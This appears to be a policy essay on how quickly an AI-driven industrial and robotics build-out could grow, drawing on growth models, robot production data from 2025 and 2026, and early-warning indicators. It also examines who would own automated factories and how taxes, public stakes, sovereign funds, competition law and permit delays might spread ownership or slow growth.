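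Consumption would delay growth further. With a half-year lag and half of output going to investment, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year lag and 30 percent of output invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70 percent of output doesn't speed up growth, because the industries that make machinery cannot expand any faster.

Governments would probably have more time than the estimate of four to five years suggests. The estimate assumes that factories run around the clock from the start and take six months to build, while most factories today take one to two years. The second doubling is also much less sudden if people consume more. At 30 percent investment and a half-year lag, it takes 3.2 years, compared with 5.3 for the first.

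There are also reasons to expect less time. Binder notes that the economy may shift towards automation and capital goods before AGI can run everything, in which case some of the slow rebuilding would already be done. A country that already makes a lot of steel and machinery, as China does, would also have less to change. The model covers only the United States and holds its net exports fixed, so it cannot show how much difference that would make. Converting existing buildings would save a few months at most, since most are in use and many are houses.

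Even the slow phase would be fast by ordinary standards. A doubling in 4.3 years means average growth of about 17 percent a year.

### How quickly robot production could grow

In Binder's round-the-clock case, the number of robots passes 20 million in about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. His industry tables cannot show whether suppliers could provide the parts. Denain and Rivière (2026) examined that question for the research group Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They estimated how many robots companies made in 2025 and how fast production had grown since 2022.

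| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months or so, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, as the robots can't yet do much useful work. They still give the trend some weight, since companies have invested little in automated production lines for humanoids and could invest more. They put more trust in figures for four-legged robots, which customers buy for inspection and security.

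Most parts would not become a limit on humanoid production for a long time. Even a million humanoids a year would need less than 0.1 percent of the cameras made today. High-precision gearboxes are the tightest limit. They convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement that a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, and the humanoid in Epoch's calculation uses six. Even if humanoid makers got all of them, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 figure. Another type of gearbox, used in elbows, sets the same cap.

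Robots with elaborate hands could need at least three times as many gearboxes. But gearboxes are much easier to make than computer chips because they require precision of micrometres instead of nanometres and no clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 without any special effort. If demand surged, output could grow 10- to 30-fold.

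In one scenario, robots suddenly become useful enough at the end of 2027 to replace a large share of manual labour. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. By the end of 2030, they could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. A cruder method, which applies the speed-ups from past wartime surges and similar shocks, gives 10 to 30 million. The lower estimates deserve more weight because they account for specific parts and factories.

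This build-up would be hard to hide. According to Denain and Rivière, making 10 million humanoids a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Foreign governments could see these factories being built long before they produced any robots.

The study mostly leaves out robots building robots and assumes people design, manage and staff the factories throughout. Denain and Rivière expect robots to speed up growth by helping to build factories and make parts, but only after the first few waves of production. Their figures therefore apply to the warning period and are of little use for estimating growth after it. Binder finds them broadly comparable with his own until the wider economy starts to expand.

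### Robots at work in late 2026

Humanoid shipments are still growing almost as fast as the trend that Denain and Rivière distrust. The market research firm Counterpoint expected more than 50,000 shipments in 2026, about three times the 2025 total, which would mean that shipments were doubling roughly every seven months (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). Makers had shipped more than 38,000 by the end of September, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

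However, there is no agreed count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three figures for the first half of the year: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a fourth figure from the head of a Chinese industry group, who put China's shipments at over 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total. The group did not disclose how it counted.

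Small robots may explain much of the gap. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, of which only 921 were full-size. Counterpoint counts about 1,000 UBTECH humanoids. Including the rest would raise Counterpoint's worldwide total from 22,000 to about 37,000. A government would need a fixed definition of a humanoid before using shipments as a warning sign.

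By Counterpoint's count, the five largest humanoid makers are all Chinese. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 in the first half of the year and Unitree more than 7,000, and together they had about three-quarters of the market. Galbot, UBTECH and Leju each shipped about 1,100 or fewer. American production is much smaller. Denain and Rivière estimate that Agility Robotics' factory makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, although the company has set a target of 10,000.

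Few of these robots do industrial work. More than 60 percent of the humanoids in Counterpoint's count went to entertainment, education, research and the collection of training data, and another 19 percent guide visitors and shoppers. About 4,000 robots went to industry, with 13 percent of the total in manufacturing and 5 percent in warehousing. The industrial share was rising, but DIGITIMES reports that shops, theme parks and public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

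The factory jobs are narrow. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) describes AgiBot robots at a plant in Nanchang that test tablets' audio and radio emissions while keeping up with the production line. 杨 reports that a heavy-load Galbot robot passed its acceptance checks on a line at the battery maker CATL in March. UBTECH's Walker robots have carried, sorted, assembled and inspected parts, but on trial lines. In August, several companies at a robotics conference in Beijing told China Economic Net that they were also working on trials with manufacturers.

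A few companies also advertise factories in which robots build robots. UBTECH opened one in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026, with a planned capacity of more than 10,000 humanoids a year. Its robots stack, unstack, load and carry goods alongside human staff. They also help with testing, according to Kanchwala's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*. Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026) reports that XPENG has begun automated production of its own humanoid, and Koetsier's *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (2026) describes an Agile Robots plant in Europe.

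The Liuzhou plant can finish a robot every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one shift a day for a year, so the same line could make five times as many if it ran round the clock. For now, UBTECH has more capacity than demand, given that it sold 921 full-size robots in half a year. Robots that carry boxes for human assemblers are also a long way from closure, which would require machines to make every part of the robots and the plant.

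### Signs that growth had started

Robot shipments alone would be a poor warning sign. The research firm IDC forecasts that more than 750,000 humanoids a year will ship by 2030, according to Gasgoo. Shipments would have to double about once a year from 2026 to reach that level, which ordinary factories with human workers might well achieve. Most of those robots could also be used for entertainment or for guiding shoppers. An industrial explosion could also begin with few humanoids if, as Drexler expects, simpler machines do most of the work. Several other measurements could show more directly whether machines were replacing the human labour that goes into each new factory.

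| Measurement | When it should change | Data available today |
|---|---|---|
| Robots' share of the work in robot and machine-tool plants | First | Capital's share of spending along supply chains is a rough substitute |
| Orders for machine tools | Within months | Trade associations publish regular figures |
| Share of output reinvested | Within about two years | National accounts, which put private investment at about 18 percent of American GDP |
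| Return on fully automated plants | Early | Company accounts; interest rates are an indirect guide |
| Electricity generation | Late | Government energy statistics |

*Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of 12 indicators that Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly, provides the substitute for robots' share of the work. The lab calculates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers, across the whole supply chain. A result of 100 percent would mean that machines could reproduce themselves without human labour. In July 2026 the share for electronics was flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak earlier this century.

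This measure can mislead because it tracks payments rather than work. A company that raises its prices will pay a larger share to its owners without automating anything. Hours of human work per machine tool, including suppliers' hours, would be a better measure, though somebody would have to collect the figures from every supplier.

In July the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two of its indicators as strong evidence of an economic transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw no decisive evidence overall. It rated each indicator by comparing recent data with simulations in which the indicator's earlier trend stopped in 2010, so one that has risen slowly for decades can score as strong evidence even if nothing new has happened. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing old upward trends.

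The data-centre boom is a small example of how a build-out that is obvious to the industry can barely show up in national statistics. Companies are building data centres very quickly, yet the lab found that output growth was near its historical average and electricity generation was growing only slightly faster than usual. Computers and similar equipment had risen as a share of business equipment, but only to the level of the early 2000s.

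An industrial explosion could start just as quietly. Machinery is only about 1 percent of American output, so doubling it would add about 1 percent to the total, which could be mistaken for ordinary growth in a good year. Machine-tool orders would show the change far more clearly. Electricity output is a better measure of the economy's eventual size but a worse early warning, because electricity is the slowest of the key industries to grow in Binder's model. If a government waited for electricity output to double, the slow phase would already be over.

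Reinvestment should rise sooner. In Binder's scenarios, investment reaches 40 percent or more of output within the first two years, over twice today's share. Returns on automated plants could rise even earlier, since high returns would be the reason to invest, but companies might not want competitors to know about them. Interest rates are public and change daily. They should rise if investors expect much higher returns elsewhere, and the lab counts current rates as mild evidence. But heavy government borrowing can also raise rates, so they mean little on their own.

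The same measurements could help to distinguish an industrial explosion from a much slower acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where tasks that need people hold back growth, output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without any acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. Up to 2040, the acceleration adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, too little to separate from the normal ups and downs of GDP. Binder's path might look much the same in the GDP figures for the first year or two. But investment's share of GDP would have to at least double on Binder's path, while it stays constant in Jones and Tonetti's simulations.

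## Who would own the automated factories

In an economy that doubles every year, seven-eighths of the factories are less than three years old. Ownership would therefore depend mostly on who paid for the recent ones, and the people best able to pay would be those already profiting from automated factories.

"Ownership" can mean legal title to a factory, control over what it does, or a claim on the income it earns. A baker with a small shop has all three. In large companies, different parties often hold them, and a policy that changes one may leave the other two unchanged.

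### Title, control and income

Suppose the founder of a listed company holds 15 percent of its shares. Each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and everyone else's carries one, so the founder casts 64 percent of the votes. The company legally owns its factories, and the other shareholders have a claim on 85 percent of the profits. But they cannot stop the founder from making products they object to, or from reinvesting all the profits instead of paying dividends. If reinvestment earned 70 percent a year, the founder would have good reason to withhold dividends for a long time.

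The public nominally owns a state-owned enterprise, while ministers and managers compete to control it. Norway founded the oil company Statoil in 1972 and at first owned all of it. Even so, the state had to curb Statoil's excesses at a few key moments, according to a study by Mark Thurber and Benedicte Tangen Istad, as described by PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford. It could do so because it had a strong system of oversight, which ownership did not guarantee. In *Transparency in Commodity-Rich Countries*, Valenza challenges the idea that state ownership itself makes governments secretive about the money from resource industries by comparing Norway with Russia, where the state owns these industries in a similar way.

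A factory run by a rented AI is harder to classify. The manufacturer owns the building and the robots, but the AI's developer can raise the price, refuse to make certain products or switch the system off. Suppose the factory earns $70 million a year before paying for its AI, which costs the developer $5 million to supply. If several developers offer equally good systems, competition keeps the price near $5 million and the manufacturer keeps most of the profit, but a developer with no rivals could charge many times as much.

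Drago and Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), expect AI developers to collect rent in this way from the whole economy. The history of railways gives some reason to doubt this. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold the goods, not to the railways' engineers or owners. Whether AI developers can collect such rent depends on how many good AI systems manufacturers can choose from, so a government that kept a register of factory owners could still miss whoever had the most power over the factories.

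### How saving could concentrate ownership

The main argument that ownership would concentrate comes from an essay by Trammell and Patel, which builds on the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty. He argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. As owners accumulated machines, workers' wages rose and each new machine earned less, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

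If robots supplied their own labour, owners could keep adding machines without running short of people to work them, so returns on capital would stay high. Nearly all income would then go to owners of capital rather than to workers, and those who saved most would grow richer relative to everyone else.

Two hypothetical owners start with equal capital and earn 70 percent a year on it, which is within Binder's range for an automated economy. One reinvests 90 percent of the income and the other 50 percent, so their capital grows at continuous rates of 0.63 and 0.35. After ten years, the first owner has e^(0.28 × 10), or about 16 times, as much capital as the second. Within six years, the first owner is also spending more than the second, despite spending only a tenth of their income.

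The same habits matter far less at today's returns. If both owners earned 5 percent, the first would be only 22 percent ahead after ten years, and a 16-fold lead would take 140 years. In that time, heirs could squander the money, wars could destroy it, or new businesses could displace old ones. Trammell and Patel expect such interruptions to become rarer, because families can already set up trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, and AI could make those commitments harder to undo.

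Ownership would also start out very unequal. Trammell and Patel cite the following 2023 figures for how American households' shares in listed companies are divided.

| Households, by wealth | Share of listed stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54 percent |
| Next 9 percent | 39 percent |
| Next 40 percent | 6 percent |
| Poorest half | 1 percent |

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel suggest that 0.95 is plausible, partly because real estate is about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a house near Kansas City, for example, doesn't help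 make robots. The highest Gini coefficient for income on record in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Ordinary savers might not be able to buy into the fastest-growing companies. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, and usually only founders, early employees and large investors can buy their shares. Small investors might catch up if AI made private companies easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would close completely.

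The argument is about relative wealth, and someone who owned almost nothing could still live better than they do today. Trammell and Patel accept that wages could be very high. But Kulveit and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if people command a shrinking share of resources, markets might stop supplying them with goods that take a lot of land or energy to produce. Entertainment could be almost free while some necessities became unaffordable.

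### What workers earn today

Labour's share of American income is at or near a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0 percent of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The figure is preliminary and due to be revised on 8 December. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) puts the peak at 66.2 percent, at the end of 1960. On a broader measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

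The exact low point is uncertain. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, put labor's share at 52.8 percent for the second quarter in a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). That is below the bureau's supposed record low for the third quarter. On 5 November the bureau raised its estimate of second-quarter pay, so Barr's figure probably comes from older data.

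None of these numbers shows that automated factories are already concentrating wealth. Barr dates the decline from 2001, long before AI could run a factory. Since the 1960 peak, labour's share has fallen by an average of 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would take more than 250 years to reach zero. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Barr also says AI might help lower- and middle-income workers most.

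Rising wages would not disprove Trammell and Patel's argument. In a simplified model in *Gradual Disempowerment*, wages grow as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete. A better test would be whether returns stay high while machinery per worker rises quickly, since in the past they have fallen.

### Would labour's share have to reach zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel describe an extreme case. His *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) identifies two ways labour's share could reach zero. Machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or capital could grow forever and leave wages far behind. The second would require returns to stay above a minimum however much capital there was. If AI equipment lost 30 percent of its value each year, mainly because better models came out, and savers wanted another 3 percent for waiting, each new machine would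 have to earn 33 percent a year indefinitely. Otherwise, capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 percent.

Binder's growth rates suggest that returns could exceed this threshold for a while. His more cautious rate of 0.59 already subtracts physical wear. Subtracting another 0.30 for obsolescence would leave 0.29, many times the return savers want. But the calculation can't show whether returns would stay high once land or customers ran short, so Albrecht is right that nobody has established the end point.

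The end point may not matter much for policy, though. Suppose workers earn $53 and owners $47 of every $100 of income. If wages doubled while capital income grew tenfold, labour's share would fall to 18 percent. Workers would be better off, but owners would have a growing advantage in buying the remaining assets.

Ben Thompson raises different objections in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone can have everything they want. He also finds it implausible that today's property laws would survive AI that capable. He expects people to keep paying for human company, art and performance. New jobs replaced farm work as the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from four-fifths in 1810 to about 1 percent now.

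The first objection is incomplete because machines that can make something for everyone will not necessarily do so. People need income, public services or charity to get what the machines make. Thompson's point about human work is stronger, but it also depends on customers having money. For example, Drago and Laine argue that parents may prefer human teachers, but governments and companies would have less reason to pay for schools if educated workers no longer earned them anything.

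It is seriously uncertain whether property law would survive, and its failure could hurt today's owners too. One commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects AI systems to end up owning most capital because they would understand new kinds of assets sooner than human investors. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic arguments about AI often rest on unstated assumptions. One such assumption is that people will keep their legal claims on machines.

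### Ways to spread ownership

The main remedies change different parts of ownership. Few of their existing versions were designed for an economy that doubles every year.

| Remedy | What it changes | Existing case or proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital or its income | Who receives the income | Yearly wealth taxes in Norway, Spain and Switzerland | New investment can go elsewhere |
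| Early public stake | Title and income, plus control if the shares carry votes | The US government's stake of about 10 percent in Intel, from 2025 | Officials may favour companies they part-own |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Title and income, held jointly | Norway's oil fund | Whoever governs controls the fund |
| Individual capital accounts | Title and income, held separately | $1,000 accounts for American children born in 2025–2028 | Holders may spend the money |
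| Windfall commitment | Income above a threshold | OpenAI's former cap on investors' returns | The company may change its promise |
| Competition law | Control over markets | Ordinary antitrust law | The same people can own every competitor |
| Tax on land and minerals | Income from natural resources | Norway's petroleum tax | The tax base may be small |

A yearly tax of 2 percent on capital would barely slow growth. It would reduce the more frugal owner's growth rate from 0.63 to 0.61 and lengthen the doubling time by about two weeks. After ten years, that owner would have 18 percent less capital than without the tax. The tax would take one thirty-fifth of a 70 percent return, compared with two-fifths of the 5 percent that capital might earn today.

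However, such a light tax would not stop ownership from concentrating. If both owners paid it, one would still end up with 16 times as much as the other. To stop the gap from widening, the government would have to tax the owner whose capital grows faster by an extra 28 percent of that capital a year. Trammell and Patel therefore want a tax that rises steeply with wealth, ideally worldwide, and call it essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality.

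How the government uses the revenue could matter as much as the tax rate. If it put the 2 percent into a public fund that reinvested the same share of its income as private owners did, the tax would move capital to the public without shrinking the total. After ten years, the fund would own about 18 percent of all capital.

Trammell and Patel also favour taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to spend before they died, so taxing it should reduce saving by less than taxing the living would. But governments can tax an inheritance only about once a generation, and the owners' fortunes in the example diverge 16-fold in just ten years, so an inheritance tax could not be the main remedy while growth was that fast.

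A public stake avoids the need to keep raising taxes. If a government takes 10 percent of the automated factories when there are 100, it has ten. After five doublings it has 320 out of 3,200, provided it reinvests at the same rate as the other owners. If all owners earn a 70 percent return and reinvest 90 percent of it, the government can spend 7 percent of its stake's value every year and keep its 10 percent share. But if it reinvests only half its return while the others reinvest 90 percent, its share falls below 1 percent within ten years. Its share would also shrink if it didn't buy 10 percent of any new shares the companies sold.

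Sellers will charge for any growth they expect, so buying shares early is not necessarily a bargain. A government gains most if it buys before other investors expect an industrial explosion, or if it receives shares in return for something factories need, such as land, electricity or subsidies. The United States got its Intel shares mainly by converting chip subsidies into equity. It took no seat on the board, so it gained legal ownership and a claim on income but little control.

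A sovereign wealth fund can hold such stakes for a whole country. Norway's is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per citizen, according to Drago and Laine. Norway built it from petroleum income, which the state could tax heavily because the oil lay under its own seabed. Governments have no equivalent initial claim on robots, so they would have to buy stakes or acquire them through taxation.

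Individual accounts would instead give each citizen separate shares. They would work only if they could invest in the fastest-growing companies, which many ordinary funds cannot. Someone who cashed out early might never catch up, so Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may have to limit how fast people can spend their capital. For the rich, they suggest a minimum spending rate, like the 5 percent that American foundations must spend each year. The minimum would have to be far higher to limit concentration at a 70 percent return.

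Companies could also commit in advance to sharing extreme profits. Under the Windfall Clause, which researchers proposed in 2020, AI companies would pledge a rising share of any profits that were large relative to world output. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and reserved the rest for its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares, about a quarter of which went to the nonprofit. After an industrial explosion, the cap would have been worth more to the public than those shares, because almost all returns would have exceeded it. However, a cap on payments to investors has no effect while a company reinvests all its profits.

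Competition law is better at spreading control than income. If a court split a company with 1,000 automated factories into ten competitors and gave the shareholders stock in each, the split itself would not change any household's wealth. Customers would gain from lower prices, and no single founder would run all 1,000 factories. According to Trammell and Patel, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed almost the opposite for AI developers. He would merge the leading projects into a few public companies, or even one, and regulate them like utilities so that anyone could buy shares.

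Land and minerals are good things to tax because their owners can't move them abroad or produce less of them. Albrecht notes that governments could tax land or consumption instead of capital, a point he credits to the economist Basil Halperin. But natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income, so a tax on those earnings can't raise more than that. Trammell and Patel expect this share to stay low for a long time, then rise towards 100 percent if solar panels and factories fill the available land. A land tax would therefore be most useful late in an industrial explosion, after ownership of the machines had concentrated.

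### Flight, capture and incentives

Capital flight could happen much faster than it does today. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor leaves existing factories in place but builds every new one in the other country. At a 5 percent return, the lower-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the higher-tax one after about eight years. At a 70 percent return, this takes seven months. Robot factories could also be built in places with no trained workers, and perhaps on the open sea or in space.

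This argument is stronger against high taxes than against low ones. An investor earning a 70 percent return might accept a 2 percent tax in a country with cheap power, nearby suppliers or fast permits. A 28 percent tax would almost certainly drive new factories away unless other countries charged something similar. Governments have occasionally forced tax havens to cooperate. The United States passed a law in 2010 that threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they hid American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Forcing a haven to cooperate would be harder if it could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

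Public ownership carries the opposite risk, that politicians capture the wealth. In Robinson, Torvik and Verdier's (2005) model of natural resources, a boom makes holding office more valuable and gives politicians more money to influence elections, so they waste more of the economy's resources. Institutions that hold politicians to account limit the damage. Public shares in automated factories would have the same effects, and the wealth at stake would double every year. A government can reduce the danger by holding shares without votes, as the United States largely did with Intel, but the founder then keeps control.

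The debate about incentives is partly about timing. Trammell and Patel argue that redistribution should become easier after full automation, because societies would no longer need to reward hard work and entrepreneurship. They admit that taxing capital would still discourage saving, and that this would reduce growth more than it does now. Albrecht is more worried about the decades before full automation. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, a tax on capital will lead them to invest less until pre-tax returns rise enough to compensate. Workers will then have fewer machines to work with and will earn less.

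Both can be right, depending on how much capital earns. A 2 percent tax could push many savers below the return they require when capital earns 5 percent, but would still leave them 68 percent when it earns 70. Governments could therefore pass a tax early but set the rate to rise only when average returns did. This would protect investment during the transition, although companies would have a strong reason to report low returns.

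### States that need neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Redistribution also requires a government that wants to redistribute. Binder argues that rulers have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that this need has helped keep rulers accountable. An automated economy could give them both money and weapons without relying on citizens. He warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate", as oil wealth already lets some rulers ignore their people.

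Kulveit and colleagues describe how governments have served citizens better because they needed them. Governments built schools because they wanted educated workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed willing soldiers. Even autocracies had to invest in education and the rule of law, which helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within two generations. Citizens visibly influence the state through elections, but the state's dependence on their work and cooperation may matter more. If machines did the work, citizens would lose much of the influence that comes from this dependence and would have to rely more on elections.

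Drago and Laine call the resulting problem the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries whose wealth in oil or minerals seems to harm their people. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, and mining supplies about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's. The similar figures for Norway and Congo show that the share alone is a poor guide to how a government treats its people.

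Laine had already argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* that society as a whole could lose its reasons to care about human beings, including many who are now comfortable, and that this is a bigger worry than inequality between people. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI use by the token (the small unit of text that language models process), concludes that governments should pass the tax soon, before they lose the incentive to do so.

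One difficulty with this solution is that a tax on AI would itself free the government from needing workers' taxes, as would a sovereign wealth fund. Individual accounts might protect citizens better, since a government that wanted revenue would have to tax capital that millions of voters owned. Trammell and Patel give a similar reason for redistributing capital and not just income, arguing that it keeps economic power spread among many people.

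They also think citizens with no economic role could keep political power, because those citizens may still be able to cause enough destruction to demand a say. Their critic from *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that biological weapons threaten people far more than they threaten governments that run on machines. A government would also have reason to reduce the danger from a population able to blackmail it. The reply is persuasive, especially if robot forces could easily put down revolts.

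*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the whole scenario, pointing out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technology will advance without interruption while people lose power. During that time, citizens of democracies could still vote to slow automation or claim a share of it.

### What oil states suggest

Oil states are the closest real test, and their results differ. *Position* lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about at least Oman. Drago's earlier version of *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and neither changed its autocratic ruler. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand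 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, but in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog think the difference depends on whether rulers face a credible threat of revolt. Rulers who face one build welfare states to keep the peace, while others can keep the money. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but consider the threat poor protection, because a ruler can return to repression once it fades, and AI surveillance could detect most plots early.

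Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy at all. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner describe two decades of research linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Much of it follows a 2001 study by the political scientist Michael Ross. But autocracies may be more common in oil regions for other reasons. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts over many decades, and found that they did not generally become more autocratic as they relied more on resources. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appears only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep much more of the oil money.

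If Ross and Andersen are right, the political danger of oil depends on who receives the income, not on the oil itself. That would be a reason against state ownership of all automated factories, at least where nobody can hold the state to account.

The exceptions may be more informative than the average effect of resource wealth. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, notes that resource-rich countries have grown more slowly on average, but that some, such as Norway and Botswana, have done well while others, such as Nigeria and Venezuela, have not. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with capable officials and little corruption for decades before it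 found oil.

Even Norway's success was not guaranteed. Its early oil industry seemed to be heading toward corruption under powerful figures from the security services, with striking similarities to Russia, according to NUPI's *Public brainpower critical for managing natural resources*. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the country eventually brought its oil wealth under political control through state participation, heavy taxes and the fund. A summary of the historian Einar Lie's *Learning by Failing* stresses that the fund's design followed earlier failures and suited Norway's institutions, so other countries may not be able to copy it.

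The comparison with oil states offers established democracies some hope, since they would already have working institutions when automation arrived, as Norway did when it found oil. But it probably understates the danger. Oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. A fully automated state would have neither constraint. Norway also had time to learn from its mistakes, since it struck oil in 1969, created its oil fund by law in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. At one doubling a year, an industrial explosion would go through 27 doublings in that time, far more than anyone expects it to sustain, so governments would have to settle within the first few years who owns the factories.

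## Permits and the speed of construction

Permits are one way governments can already gain time to settle who owns the factories. In most countries, companies need official permission to build a large factory, mine or power plant, and getting it can take longer than construction. How much this would slow an industrial explosion depends on how long companies have to wait and what they can do in the meantime.

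### What a delay does to growth

A permit slows growth most directly when it leaves expensive capital idle. Binder has a one-sector model of this effect, in which owners reinvest all output and each new plant starts work *L* years after they pay for it. If capital would grow at a rate *k* without any delay, its actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *k* × e^(−*gL*).

The exponential term is there because owners paid for today's new plants *L* years ago, when the economy was smaller. With *k* = 0.8 a year, the economy doubles in about 10 months with no delay, in 1.8 years with a two-year delay and in 2.9 years with a five-year delay. Long delays also reduce how much better factories speed up growth. With a five-year delay, doubling *k* to 1.6 shortens the doubling time only from 2.9 years to 2.2.

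The formula overstates the effect of most permits, because companies rarely buy all their steel and machinery before they have a permit. Suppose land, design work and deposits make up a tenth of a plant's cost, and the owner spends the rest only after approval. A two-year wait then lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to about 13, rather than 22. Companies also spend gradually once construction starts, which is why *The AI Industrial Explosion* counts a six-month build as a lag of about three months.

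If companies can apply long before they need a plant, a wait of fixed length mainly postpones the start of growth. But a company that doubles in size every year and faces a two-year wait must apply now for four times as many plants as it is currently building. With *k* = 0.8, an industry that starts two years late will also be about a fifth of the size it would otherwise have been on any later date.

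An annual cap on approvals turns exponential growth into linear growth. If officials approve at most 100 factories a year, a country that starts with 100 can grow by 100 percent in the first year but only 20 percent in the fifth. Refusing permits stops growth in that place, though the company may build somewhere else.

The table starts with 100 factories and *k* = 0.8, and ignores wear and shortages.

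| Permit system | Growth | Factories after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Doubles every 10 months | 5,500 | 300,000 |
| Two-year wait with all the capital tied up | Doubles every 1.8 years | 660 | 4,300 |
| Two-year queue that companies can join in advance | Starts two years late | 1,100 | 60,000 |
| At most 100 approvals a year | Straight line | 600 | 1,100 |
| Refusal | None | 100 | 100 |

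After five years, the country has roughly 600 to 1,100 factories in all three cases (tied-up capital, the queue and the cap). After ten years, it has more than 50 times as many with the queue as with the cap.

A queue for permits can also cap construction, even if nobody intends it to. Suppose an office can decide 1,000 applications a year, and companies submit 1,000 in the first year, and the number doubles each year after that. By the end of the fourth year, the office has received 15,000 applications and decided 4,000, so a new applicant faces an 11-year wait. How much permits slow an industrial explosion could therefore depend on how fast the permit office grows. But a limit on the number of permits would restrict construction less than it appeared to if one application could cover 50 factories.

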